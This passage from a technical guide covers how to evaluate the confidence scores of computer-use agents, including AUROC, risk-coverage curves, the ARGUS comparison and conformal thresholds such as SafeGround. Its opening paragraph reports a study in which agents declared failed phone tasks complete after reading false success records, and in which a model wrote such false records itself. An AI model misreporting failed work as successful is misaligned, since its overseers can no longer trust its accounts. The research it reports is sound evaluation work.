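When evaluators ask about confidence after an action, the agent's own notes may also influence its answer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave models a phone screen showing that the last step had failed and a false record that it had succeeded. The four models tested in every setting declared the task complete in 84% to 96% of cases. In a separate test, a model wrote such records from the screens before and after a failed step, and it reported success 39% of the time. Evaluators should therefore ask about confidence both with and without the notes visible, and state which condition they used for each result.

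### Controls

The prompt asking for a confidence estimate should have the same wording for every agent and every program. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount for good and bad repairs, so they became more accurate, but the agent got no better at spotting failures. If an evaluator used the bug-finding prompt only for unfamiliar software, the lower estimates would make the agent seem to recognize that the software was unfamiliar.

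One wording may also suit some models better than others, so the evaluator should write several, use all of them with every model and task, and report how much the results vary. Kim and Moon averaged over three wordings. When they asked which of two tasks a model would do better on, they presented the tasks in both orders.

What the agent is asked to rate can also matter. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models rate their answers to 38 kinds of text tasks on seven scales. Models' ratings of the effort a task had required, or of their ability to do it, often predicted errors better than their confidence ratings did. The best scale beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average, although picking the best of seven after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. The team put the scales in random order but always asked for confidence last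 so that it wouldn't influence the other ratings, which may have influenced confidence instead. To check for such effects, the team also tried asking for one rating at a time and replacing the numbers with words, and found that the ratings were robust to both changes. An evaluator who adds a question about effort should use a pilot to choose it before the main test.

Every action needs a score, including those with unusable output. Suppose an agent attempts 100 clicks, of which 80 are right, 12 are wrong and 8 have no readable coordinates. Leaving out the 8 unreadable clicks raises its accuracy from 80% to 87% and removes the cases in which it may have been most confused. The evaluator should count them as wrong and decide in advance what confidence to give them if the agent stated none. Giving them the lowest score favors the agent, so the evaluator should repeat the analysis using the agent's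 average score. If the click is valid but the agent didn't state its confidence, the evaluator can ask once more and should report how often this happened. Kim and Moon excluded a model from an analysis if fewer than 90% of its replies followed the requested format. This keeps the data clean but limits their results to models that follow such instructions.

The evaluator should also run the same tasks without asking about confidence. The question may make an agent more careful or distract it, and having to report uncertainty can lower its success on whole tasks. For single clicks, the evaluator can avoid this problem by recording the click before asking about it. Li and colleagues used every confidence method to score the same original click, so no method could change the action being scored. In a longer run, the evaluator can ask the question in a copy of the conversation and delete the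 answer before the agent continues. If the question has to stay in the run, the evaluator should compare runs with and without it on success rate, number of steps and how often the agent stops or asks for help.

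## Testing whether confidence predicts correct actions

Once every proposed click has a confidence score and a label, an evaluator can check whether the right clicks tend to have the higher scores. The usual measure is AUROC, which Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of models that choose among listed options, write as

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer, and C⁻ is the confidence of a randomly drawn wrong answer. The last term counts each tie as half. A value below 0.5 means that the agent tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

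### Ten clicks

Suppose an agent proposes ten clicks, of which four are wrong.

| Click | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .70 | .65 | .60 | .50 | .40 |
| Result | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

Pairing each of the six correct clicks with each of the four incorrect ones gives 24 pairs. For each incorrect click, the evaluator counts the correct clicks with higher confidence. There are two for the incorrect click at 0.85, four for the one at 0.70, and six for each of those at 0.50 and 0.40. The correct click has higher confidence in 18 of the 24 pairs, so AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

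AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would still be 0.75 if the agent halved all ten. It also doesn't measure the agent's accuracy or how serious its errors are, so a click that sends a payment to the wrong person counts the same as one that picks the wrong font.

AUROC also stays the same wherever the errors are in the ranking, as long as the number of misordered pairs doesn't change. Suppose clicks 1, 8, 9 and 10 were the wrong ones. The wrong click at .95 would outrank all six right clicks, and the other three wrong clicks would rank below them, so AUROC would again be 18/24. But if the harness carried out only clicks with confidence of at least .90, the original agent would make no mistakes, while this one would get one of its two clicks wrong.

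### Ties from round numbers

Models that state their confidence as a number use only a few different numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that the language model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one text classification dataset, and stated 95% confidence more than half the time.

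Suppose the agent in the example gave 90% confidence to its first eight clicks and 50% to the last two. The six correct clicks rank above the two wrong ones at 50%, giving 12 correctly ordered pairs, and tie with the two wrong ones at 90%, giving 12 ties. If each tie counts as half, AUROC is (12 + 6)/24, or 0.75 again. Counting ties as successes would give 1.0 and counting them as failures would give 0.5, so evaluators should check how their software treats ties. They should also report how many different confidence values the agent used, because this agent offers only one useful threshold while the original agent offers many.

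In an extreme case, a few answers determine the AUROC. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small language models 524 trivia questions. On average, they gave at least 95% confidence to 91.7% of their answers. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, which Cacioli attributes to the 3% to 13% of answers given lower confidence. Cacioli proposes rejecting a confidence score if it has fewer than three different values or if more than 95% of the scores fall on the same side of 50%. This screen is a sensible warning but too strict as a rule, since it would reject the two-value agent above, whose low score identified half of its errors without a false alarm.

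Even when a model gives many answers the same probability, only a small share of the pairs of right and wrong answers may be tied. Brom and Weigang tested Jev, a commercial model that rounds its probabilities to two decimals, on 1,000 requests in Portuguese. Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and 724 of those were right. The other four were among its 53 errors, so ties at 1.00 account for only about 6% of the pairs of right and wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.905.

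An evaluator with access to token probabilities can break ties between confidence scores by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighting each by its probability. When Merdjanovska and colleagues did this, the number of distinct scores per dataset rose from at most 12 to at least 630. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the model's rounding had hidden little information about its errors.

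### How precise the result is

In the ten-click example, each wrong click accounts for a quarter of the pairs. If click 3 had been right, there would be 21 pairs, 19 of them in the right order, and AUROC would rise from 0.75 to 0.90. Adding more right clicks would not make the estimate much more precise, because the evaluator would still be comparing them with the same few errors. The precision of AUROC depends mostly on the number of cases of the rarer outcome, which for a skilled agent is errors.

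In Brom and Weigang's results, the AUROC estimate was less precise for the model that made fewer errors. On 1,000 requests in English, Jev made 38 errors, and the 95% interval for its AUROC was 0.833 to 0.944. A weaker model made 185 errors on the same requests, and its interval was about half as wide, from 0.822 to 0.875.

*GroundingPI* (2026) lists a score of 97.88% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-v2, which is about 27 errors in 1,272 items. With so few errors, an evaluator needs harder items, or many more of them, to estimate the model's AUROC precisely.

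Wrong labels lower the measured AUROC. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found in a simulation that they also make confidence methods look more alike.

Clicks in the same program resemble each other, so the confidence interval for AUROC should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole programs instead of individual clicks. If the ten clicks came from three programs, for example, each bootstrap sample would draw three programs with replacement and include all the clicks from each program drawn.

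| Program | Confidence of right clicks | Confidence of wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | .95, .80 | .40 |
| B | .90, .60 | .70 |
| C | .75, .65 | .85, .50 |

The evaluator draws three programs at random, allowing repeats, and takes all the clicks from each. If the draw is A, A and B, the clicks from A count twice. 17 of 18 pairs are then in the right order, so AUROC is 0.94. If the draw is A, C and C, 20 of 30 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.67. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the AUROC values as the interval.

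A real test needs far more than three programs. Even ScreenSpot-Pro has only 23, below the usual minimum of about 50, so a confidence interval computed from it may be too narrow.

To compare two confidence methods, the evaluator should calculate both AUROCs on each draw and take the interval of their difference. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) does this with 2,000 draws, although it draws single questions. It discards draws that contain only right or only wrong answers because AUROC is undefined for them. If many draws are discarded, there are too few errors for the test.

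### ARGUS

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARGUS, the broadest comparison of confidence methods for clicks. ARGUS applies 27 methods to four open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a compressed version of the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B are general models, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B specialize in operating software. The four test sets are ScreenSpot-v2, ScreenSpot-Pro, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision, another set of desktop screenshots. Accuracy ranges from 15.2% to 95.5% across the 16 pairings of model and test set.

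For each item, the team recorded one click chosen without randomness and labeled it correct if it landed in the target's box. They then collected five randomly sampled clicks, three clicks after rewording the instruction, and three after slightly altering the image. They used all 27 methods to score the original click.

The team gave the methods that need labeled clicks 20% of the items to learn from and tested every method on the other 80%, repeating this with 50 random splits. The data was split by item rather than by program, so a classifier could learn from some clicks in a program and be tested on others in the same program. It may have partly learned which programs are hard. Pooling easy and hard programs raises AUROC for the other methods too.

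The table shows the range of AUROC over the 16 pairings for each family of methods. One column uses the family's best method in each pairing, and the other uses the family's average.

| Family and number of methods | What the score uses | Best method | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (5) | Probabilities of the tokens in the response | .66–.87 | .63–.85 |
| Repeated clicks (6) | How much the responses vary when the model tries again | .51–.82 | .50–.78 |
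| Hybrid (3) | How many repeated clicks land near the original one, mostly combined with token probabilities | .70–.87 | .59–.84 |
| Attention (3) | How strongly the model draws on each earlier token | .69–.85 | .69–.84 |
| Activations (5) | Trained classifiers, or the distance from the activations of past clicks | .76–.89 | .64–.76 |
| Asking the model (3) | P(True) and two ways of asking for a number | .52–.72 | .49–.62 |
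| Altered input (2) | Whether the click moves when the wording or image changes | .57–.77 | .56–.76 |

A method that uses activations had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 16 pairings. But the average for this family of methods was the highest in only one pairing, because a simple measure of how far a click's activations lie from those of correct clicks often did worse than chance. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, that measure had an AUROC of 0.386, while a variant that subtracts the distance from clicks in general reached 0.859. Kumar and colleagues' description of the family as the most stable therefore fits only its better methods. The two trained classifiers did well almost everywhere, so they are a good first choice for an evaluator with access to activations and a few hundred labeled clicks.

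Asking the model for its confidence worked worst, and Li and colleagues found the same with three other open agents on ScreenSpot-Pro. Confidence stated on a scale from 1 to 10 had AUROCs of 0.395 to 0.463, so the agents were slightly more confident when they were wrong. The entropy of the coordinate digits, with more weight on the leading digits, had AUROCs of 0.790 to 0.900. Neither study tested the other's best method, so it is not known whether digit entropy can match a trained classifier.

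The intervals reported in ARGUS are too narrow to show how much the results would vary with other clicks. For POINTS-GUI on ScreenSpot-v2, the best AUROC is 0.843 with an interval of 0.839 to 0.848, although the model made only about 57 errors. ARGUS computes this interval by resampling the results of 50 splits, all of which reuse the same clicks. Running more splits would narrow the interval further without adding evidence about new clicks. The paper's significance tests have the same problem, so the small differences it reports between leading methods may not hold on new clicks.

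### Whether a good method stays good

To test whether an evaluator could choose one confidence method and use it everywhere, Kumar and colleagues ranked the methods by AUROC for each pairing of model and test set, then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

They also tested three commercial models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same four sets. The developers of these models don't reveal token probabilities, activations or attention, so only eight of the methods could be used.

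| Rankings compared | Methods | Pairs of rankings | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same open model, different test sets | 27 | 24 | 0.79 |
| Different open models, same test set | 27 | 24 | 0.69 |
| All pairs of open rankings | 27 | 120 | 0.705 |
| Different open models, same test set | 8 | 24 | 0.62 |
| Open and commercial models, same test set | 8 | 12 | 0.08 |
| All pairs of commercial rankings | 8 | 66 | 0.13 |

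Among the open models, the methods rank in a fairly consistent order, especially across test sets for the same model. The highest correlation, 0.969, was between the rankings for POINTS-GUI on OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro. These correlations probably overstate the consistency that matters for choosing between good methods, because some methods do badly everywhere, which raises the correlation. The list also contains near-duplicates, including two pairs of methods with identical AUROCs for every combination of model and test set.

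A method that does well on average can still fail on a particular benchmark. Measuring confidence by how often repeated clicks agree gave an AUROC of 0.771 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on OSWorld-G, but only 0.505 for the same model on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is barely better than chance.

The ranking of methods does not carry over reliably from open to commercial models. The mean correlation is 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.37, and the 12 individual correlations run from −0.76 to 0.88. All 12 use the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so another open model's ranking might have predicted the commercial results better or worse. Having only eight methods doesn't explain the low mean, since rankings of the same eight on the open models had a mean correlation of 0.62. The rankings on the commercial models also had little in common with each other.

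In six of the 12 commercial pairings, the best method was to measure the share of repeated clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the original click. In the other six, it was to use the confidence number the model stated. The evaluator of a commercial model therefore has to compare methods on labeled clicks from that model. This is affordable, since the calls for GPT-5.4 on ScreenSpot-Pro cost $85.75.

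Newer models have overtaken all seven models in ARGUS, so its AUROCs don't describe current agents. ARGUS also tested the commercial models with one attempt and no tools, which is an unusual handicap. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro under these conditions and 85.4% when it could crop and zoom. Many of its errors in ARGUS may therefore come from targets that were too small to make out. A confidence score that detects those errors might not detect the ones that remain when the agent can zoom in.

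### A suspiciously high score

The highest AUROC in ARGUS is 0.966, for Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence on ScreenSpot-v2, which means its confidence separated correct clicks from wrong ones very well. That score is hard to take at face value because Gemini's accuracy was only 44.7%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 88.3% on the same set, and GPT-5.4 got 87.0% under the same restrictions as Gemini.

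Kumar and colleagues examined the 273 scored items and found that Gemini's confidence fell into two groups. (ARGUS stores the score as a risk, so a stored value of 1 means no confidence.) Their percentages work out to these counts:

| Gemini's confidence | Right clicks | Wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|
| High, averaging 94% | 119 | 6 |
| Zero | 3 | 145 |

Assigning each group a single confidence value gives an AUROC of 0.968, so the split between the groups accounts for nearly all of the result. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Gemini's confidence is informative. The counts show that it separates right clicks from wrong ones, but not what caused the errors.

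Many of them may have been format errors. ARGUS's software took coordinates as fractions from 0 to 1, whereas Google's *bounding box detection* gives them on a scale from 0 to 1000, with the vertical coordinate first. In about 10% of its responses with a click, Gemini mixed the scales, giving one coordinate as a fraction and the other as a number up to 1000. The software rejected these responses. If Gemini sometimes also swapped the two coordinates, the software would have accepted the click but put it in the wrong place, even if Gemini had found the right control.

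It is also odd that 54% of the scores were exactly zero, because an agent that is unsure where to click on an easy screen would more plausibly give 30% or 50%. Kumar and colleagues report that Gemini left out its confidence in about half of its calls. If the software had turned these missing values into zeros, the AUROC would mostly show that incomplete responses tend to be wrong. The researchers state that the software recorded the values as missing, which is evidence against this explanation, and the similar percentages may be a coincidence. They have released the responses, so another evaluator could check.

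Agreement among Gemini's repeated clicks had an AUROC of only 0.557 on this set, so the clicks were almost as consistent when they were wrong as when they were right. A systematic format error would have this effect, but so would confidently choosing the wrong control.

If Gemini's low confidence reflected uncertainty about what was on the screen, it is evidence of self-knowledge. If it reflected a malformed response, the score may still help the harness reject bad clicks, but a simple format check could do the same.

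The same doubt applies to a broader claim in the paper. Kumar and colleagues report that one way of asking models for a numerical confidence rating had a mean AUROC of 0.684 for commercial models and 0.597 for general open models, and they suggest that better metacognition may explain part of the gap. But Gemini's mean was 0.825, and excluding Gemini lowers the commercial mean to about 0.61, which removes most of the gap.

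To keep format errors from counting as wrong clicks, an evaluator should let each model use its own coordinate format, as *PointerBench* (2026) does for specialized models. Unreadable responses need a separate label, like the "No Prediction" that *MedSPOT* (2026) records, so that the evaluator can calculate AUROC with and without them. When a model does much worse than expected, it is also worth swapping the x and y coordinates or changing their scale for a sample of wrong clicks. If many then land on the target, the test has been measuring trouble with the format.

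### How far a click missed

AUROC treats all wrong clicks alike, whether they land just outside the target or on the other side of the screen. Kumar and colleagues also tested how well each method ranked the wrong clicks by distance. They divided the distance from the click to the target's center by the square root of the target's area, so that a distance of 50 pixels counts as a bigger miss for a small icon than for a large panel.

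In 14 of the 16 pairings of open model and test set, the best method for detecting errors was not the best for ranking them by distance. Some disagreement was likely with 27 methods and many near-ties, and in three of the 14 cases the two best methods came from the same family. Still, activation methods were usually best at detecting errors, while in most pairings the best method for distance compared several clicks by the model. This is plausible because clicks scattered over the whole screen suggest a large miss, while a classifier trained only on "right" and "wrong" labels gets no information about distance. For the commercial models, the same method was best at both tasks in nine of 12 pairings, but only eight methods were available.

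Li and colleagues' results suggest why one score may not suit every error. Across their agents, entropy in the hundreds digit of the coordinates was the best single predictor of a wrong click, with an average AUROC of 0.82, against 0.77 for the tens digit and 0.65 for the units. But among EvoCUA-8B's clicks with hundreds digits that matched the target's, the tens digit was the best predictor, at 0.812, and the hundreds digit fell to 0.746.

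A click's distance from its target is only a rough guide to harm. A click that misses "Archive" by 20 pixels may hit "Delete", while one that lands far away on an empty background does nothing. An evaluator who cares about harm should record what each wrong click hit and calculate AUROC separately for the wrong clicks that would change something.

A good AUROC also doesn't mean the harness can locate the target. Kumar and colleagues drew a circle around each click, just large enough to contain the target's center 90% of the time. For the open models, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the circles covered much of the screen. Adjusting each circle's size to the confidence score reduced the average radius for UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels. But a circle that wide still contains dozens of controls, so even when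 the score correctly identifies a wrong click, the agent has to look again or ask.

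## Measuring what is gained when the agent declines to act

In selective execution, the harness carries out a click only if the agent's confidence in it reaches a threshold. Otherwise the agent checks, asks, or hands the click to someone else. The evaluator measures how many errors this prevents and how many correct clicks it delays.

The method comes from research on classification with a reject option, in which a program may leave a doubtful item unlabeled. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) cites Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition as an early source. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits El-Yaniv and colleagues (2010) with the curve that evaluators now use.

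### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of proposed clicks that the harness carries out, and risk is the share of those clicks that are wrong. For a threshold t:

coverage(t) = clicks with confidence of at least t / all clicks

risk(t) = wrong clicks with confidence of at least t / clicks with confidence of at least t

Lowering the threshold past the ten clicks from the AUROC example, one at a time, gives ten pairs of values.

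| Threshold | .95 | .90 | .85 | .80 | .75 | .70 | .65 | .60 | .50 | .40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong clicks carried out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risk | 0 | 0 | .33 | .25 | .20 | .33 | .29 | .25 | .33 | .40 |

The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Risk is 0 at 20% coverage, because the two most confident clicks are right. It is 0.20 at 50% coverage, and at 100% it equals the agent's overall error rate of 0.40.

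The curve rises when the next click is wrong and falls when it is right, because a right click lowers the share of clicks that are wrong. A stricter threshold can therefore result in fewer clicks and a higher risk. At a threshold of .85, the harness carries out three clicks with a risk of 0.33, while at .60 it carries out eight with a risk of 0.25. The left end of any such curve fluctuates sharply because it depends on very few clicks.

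The harness has to carry out or decline tied clicks together, so the evaluator should treat each group of ties as one step. Some software instead sorts tied clicks by their order in the file and draws a separate point for each.

### Summarizing the curve in one number

The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AURC. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, calculate it as the average risk over all n coverage levels:

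AURC = (1/n) × (risk for the top click + risk for the top 2 + … + risk for all n)

For the ten clicks, AURC is 0.239. A perfect ranking, with all six right clicks first, would score 0.113 rather than zero, because at high coverage the harness has to carry out some wrong clicks. A random ranking has an expected AURC of 0.40, since its expected risk equals the overall error rate at every level of coverage.

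Raw AURC depends on accuracy as well as self-knowledge. An agent that gets 5% of its clicks wrong and ranks its clicks at random has an expected AURC of 0.05, which is better than the 0.113 for a perfect ranking of the ten clicks. Raw AURC is therefore reasonable for choosing which agent to use, but it is a poor guide to which agent knows when it is wrong.

One correction subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, leaving the excess. For the ten clicks, this is 0.239 − 0.113 = 0.126. The excess still depends on accuracy, because a random ranking has more room to do badly when there are more errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) therefore divides it by the largest gain a ranking could make over chance:

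normalized AURC = (AURC − AURC of perfect ranking) / (AURC of random ranking − AURC of perfect ranking)

This score is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The ten clicks score 0.44, so the agent's confidence achieves 56% of the possible gain over random. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) also measures gain over random, but it is 0 for random and 1 for perfect. Researchers often calculate it only up to a rejection rate of 30% or 50%, because a harness that declined more often would be of little use.

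PRR and AUROC can rank scores differently. In ARGUS, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, a classifier trained on activations had a higher AUROC than the best score based on token probabilities (0.883 against 0.873) but a lower PRR (0.861 against 0.879). Kumar and colleagues warn that PRR still depends on accuracy and is easiest to interpret when the agents being compared are about equally accurate.

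### What is wrong with AURC

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. The most confident click counts at every level of coverage, and at the lowest levels it is averaged with few others. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) expresses AURC as a weighted sum of errors, which makes the weights easy to compare. Among 1,000 clicks, an error on the most confident one counts about eleven times as much as an error on one ranked in the middle.

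They propose dividing by all clicks instead of only those carried out:

generalized risk(t) = wrong clicks with confidence of at least t / all clicks

The area under this curve, AUGRC, gives an error ranked first only twice the weight of one in the middle. It also has a simple relation to accuracy (a) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

This is half the chance that, of two clicks drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher confidence. The last term is what remains when the ranking is perfect, so subtracting it leaves a measure of ranking alone. The table compares the measures on the ten clicks, on the same clicks with errors at positions 1, 8, 9 and 10, and on random rankings.

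| | AUROC | AURC | Excess | Normalized AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten clicks | 0.75 | 0.239 | 0.126 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Errors at 1, 8, 9 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.358 | 0.245 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Ten clicks ranked at random | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.287 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Many clicks, 5% wrong, ranked at random | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.025 |

Moving one error to the top makes AURC much worse and leaves AUROC and AUGRC unchanged. Normalizing doesn't help, because it only rescales AURC.

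Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one case, a method scored better on AURC despite lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, largely because of four confident errors among the other method's 446. The other method's most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabeled images. Computer-use tests have the same weakness, since some clicks that count as errors land on an equivalent control, and an agent has good reason to be confident about those.

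An evaluator who expects the harness to run at low coverage may well prefer AURC, because it punishes confident errors. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that when two models are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve (the curve whose area is AUROC) at every point if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve at every point. So if AUROC and AURC rank the two models differently, the curves must cross, as they do for the two sets of ten clicks. The original set is safer at 10% and 20% coverage, and the rearranged set is safer at 60% and 70%.

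If the evaluator knows how the agent will be used, a single point on the curve is more informative than any area under it. This point can be given as the risk at a fixed coverage, such as 0.25 at 80%, or as the coverage at a target risk, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports for several targets. Both measures depend on accuracy as well as self-knowledge, which is appropriate because users experience the agent's skill and self-knowledge together. AUROC, or AUGRC minus its last term, is better for comparing self-knowledge alone.

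### Choosing a threshold on one set and testing it on another

A good curve doesn't guarantee a good threshold for abstaining. *CUSP* (2026) cautions that the area under a similar curve is an offline measure and does not by itself demonstrate an abstention policy. The evaluator draws the curve after seeing every answer, but the harness has to decide on each click as it comes.

The ten clicks show the danger of choosing a threshold and reporting its risk on the same items. The agent made no errors at the .90 threshold, but only two clicks reached it. Even an agent that was wrong 78% of the time would get two clicks in a row right about 5% of the time. To be 95% sure that the true risk is at most 5%, the evaluator would need 59 such clicks without an error.

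The evaluator should choose the threshold on calibration items, fix it, and then measure coverage and risk on separate test items. If the claim is about new programs, the two sets should contain different programs. The evaluator can also allow for chance by using the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would still occur at least 5% of the time. For 10 errors in 100 accepted clicks, the observed risk is 10% and the bound is about 16%. A harness with a 15% risk limit should therefore reject that threshold, even though the observed risk is below the limit.

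### SafeGround

*SafeGround* applies this procedure to clicks. The model produces ten clicks for the same screenshot and instruction at a temperature of 1. The software divides the screen into a grid of small patches and calculates the share of clicks in each. It drops patches with no more than 30% of the busiest patch's share, joins neighboring patches that remain into regions, and scores each region by its average share per patch.

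It then calculates three measures of spread. The first is how close the second-best region's score comes to the best. The second is the entropy of the region scores, divided by its maximum. The third is one minus the sum of the squared scores, where the scores are first scaled to add up to 1. The final uncertainty is a weighted sum that gives the third measure 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each.

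Suppose six of the ten clicks land in one patch on the warehouse program's arrow icon and the other four land in one patch on another icon. The region scores are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.67, 0.97 and 0.48 for the three measures and a total uncertainty of about 0.62. If all ten clicks landed in the same patch, the total would be 0.02, assuming the entropy of a single region is zero.

To set the threshold, SafeGround sorts the calibration clicks by uncertainty and tries each value as a cutoff. For each cutoff, it counts the accepted clicks and the errors among them, and calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound. It keeps the loosest cutoff whose bound stays within the user's risk limit. If none does, it reports that the limit is unattainable.

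SafeGround evaluated six models on ScreenSpot-Pro, using 20% of the items for calibration and 80% for testing. When a click was too uncertain, the system passed the item to Gemini 3 Pro, which got 53.3% right when given every item. The table shows AUROC for SafeGround's spread measure and for average token probability, then each model's accuracy alone and with Gemini's help at two risk limits.

| Model | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, spread | Alone | With Gemini, limit 0.34 | With Gemini, limit 0.46 |
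|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.698 | 0.753 | 52.4% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.758 | 0.806 | 45.5% | 53.4% | 49.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.802 | 41.6% | 53.7% | 50.4% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | not available | 0.779 | 45.7% | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | not available | 0.816 | 40.8% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 0.611 | 0.634 | 46.9% | unattainable | 53.1% |

With Holo1.5-7B, the combined system did better than either of its models alone, so the two models must have made some different errors. But the strictest error limit shown still allows up to 34% of the clicks the small model carries out to be wrong, and GTA1-7B could not meet even a 42% limit. The limit doesn't cover the clicks that Gemini takes over. The best system in the table still got 41% of all items wrong.

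The average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the limit over 100 random splits. This is encouraging, but the stated guarantee is stronger because it requires at least 95% of calibration sets to yield a threshold whose true risk is within the limit. The average doesn't show how many splits exceeded that limit.

The proof also covers only one threshold fixed in advance, but the procedure tries hundreds and keeps the loosest that passes, so a bad threshold is more likely to pass by chance. An evaluator could avoid this by listing ten thresholds beforehand and calculating each bound at 0.5% instead of 5%. The bound assumes that clicks are independent, so it is too optimistic when many come from the same program.

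The threshold is valid only for the settings used in calibration. For Holo1.5-3B, the AUROC of the spread measure was 0.806 at a temperature of 1 and 0.682 at 0.3, where the clicks vary less. The team notes that the method may be less informative for models that nearly always give the same answer. Such a model could click the same wrong icon every time, and the low spread would make it look certain.

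### When new software differs from the calibration set

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that new items must resemble the calibration items as closely as if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. SafeGround's random splits satisfy this by design, since the same programs appear in both sets, but items from a new program generally don't.

Suppose an evaluator sets a confidence threshold of 80% using familiar software, then applies the same threshold to novel software. In both cases, the agent gives at least 80% confidence to 90% of its right clicks and 20% of its wrong ones. The only difference is the share of clicks that are wrong.

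| | Familiar software | Novel software |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks proposed | 250 | 250 |
| Wrong clicks proposed | 20 | 150 |
| Right clicks carried out | 207 | 90 |
| Wrong clicks carried out | 4 | 30 |
| Coverage | 84% | 48% |
| Risk | 1.9% | 25% |

On the familiar software, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 4.3%, so the threshold meets a 5% limit. On the novel software, a quarter of the clicks the agent carries out are wrong. The agent is no worse at ranking its clicks there, and grouping them as above or below the threshold gives an AUROC of 0.85 on both kinds of software. It also declines far more often on the novel software, but not often enough to meet the limit.

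Adding a few novel programs to the calibration set won't fix this. If they supplied 100 of 1,000 calibration clicks, the overall risk would be about 3.3% and the bound about 4.5%. The threshold would still pass, even though the risk on novel software remained 25%. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that find the part of a video matching a description. One model's predicted ranges contained the right answer 87.9% of the time overall but only 75.2% of the time in the group labeled "long". A mismatch can break a guarantee even within one test set. Kumar and colleagues suspect this happened when Gemini's click regions on ScreenSpot-Pro fell short of their targets.

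Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) present *CORA*, a system that decides which actions a phone agent may carry out. They propose weighting each calibration step by its app's share of real steps divided by that app's share of calibration steps. If an app supplies 10% of the calibration steps and 30% of the real ones, each of its steps counts three times. This helps when the mix of apps changes, but not when an app is absent from the calibration set, because there are no steps to weight. The video study found the same limit. Reweighting fully repaired the transfer between two datasets in one direction but failed in the other.

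For novel software, the evaluator needs to set a separate threshold using labeled clicks from other novel programs, then test it on programs that weren't used to set it. If the agent can't meet the limit in that test, the harness should ask about every click until there are enough labels.

### Weighting errors by consequence

The measures so far count every wrong click the same and don't penalize declining, but a needless question wastes someone's time. The evaluator should therefore report the share of right clicks that the harness carries out, which *SafeGround* calls power. At 50% coverage, the harness carries out four of the ten-click agent's six right clicks, so power is 67%. Needless interruptions can be kept rare. In tests by Feng and colleagues, *CORA* referred 19.2% of steps for a second look in tasks designed to involve harm, but only 0.4% in ordinary tasks.

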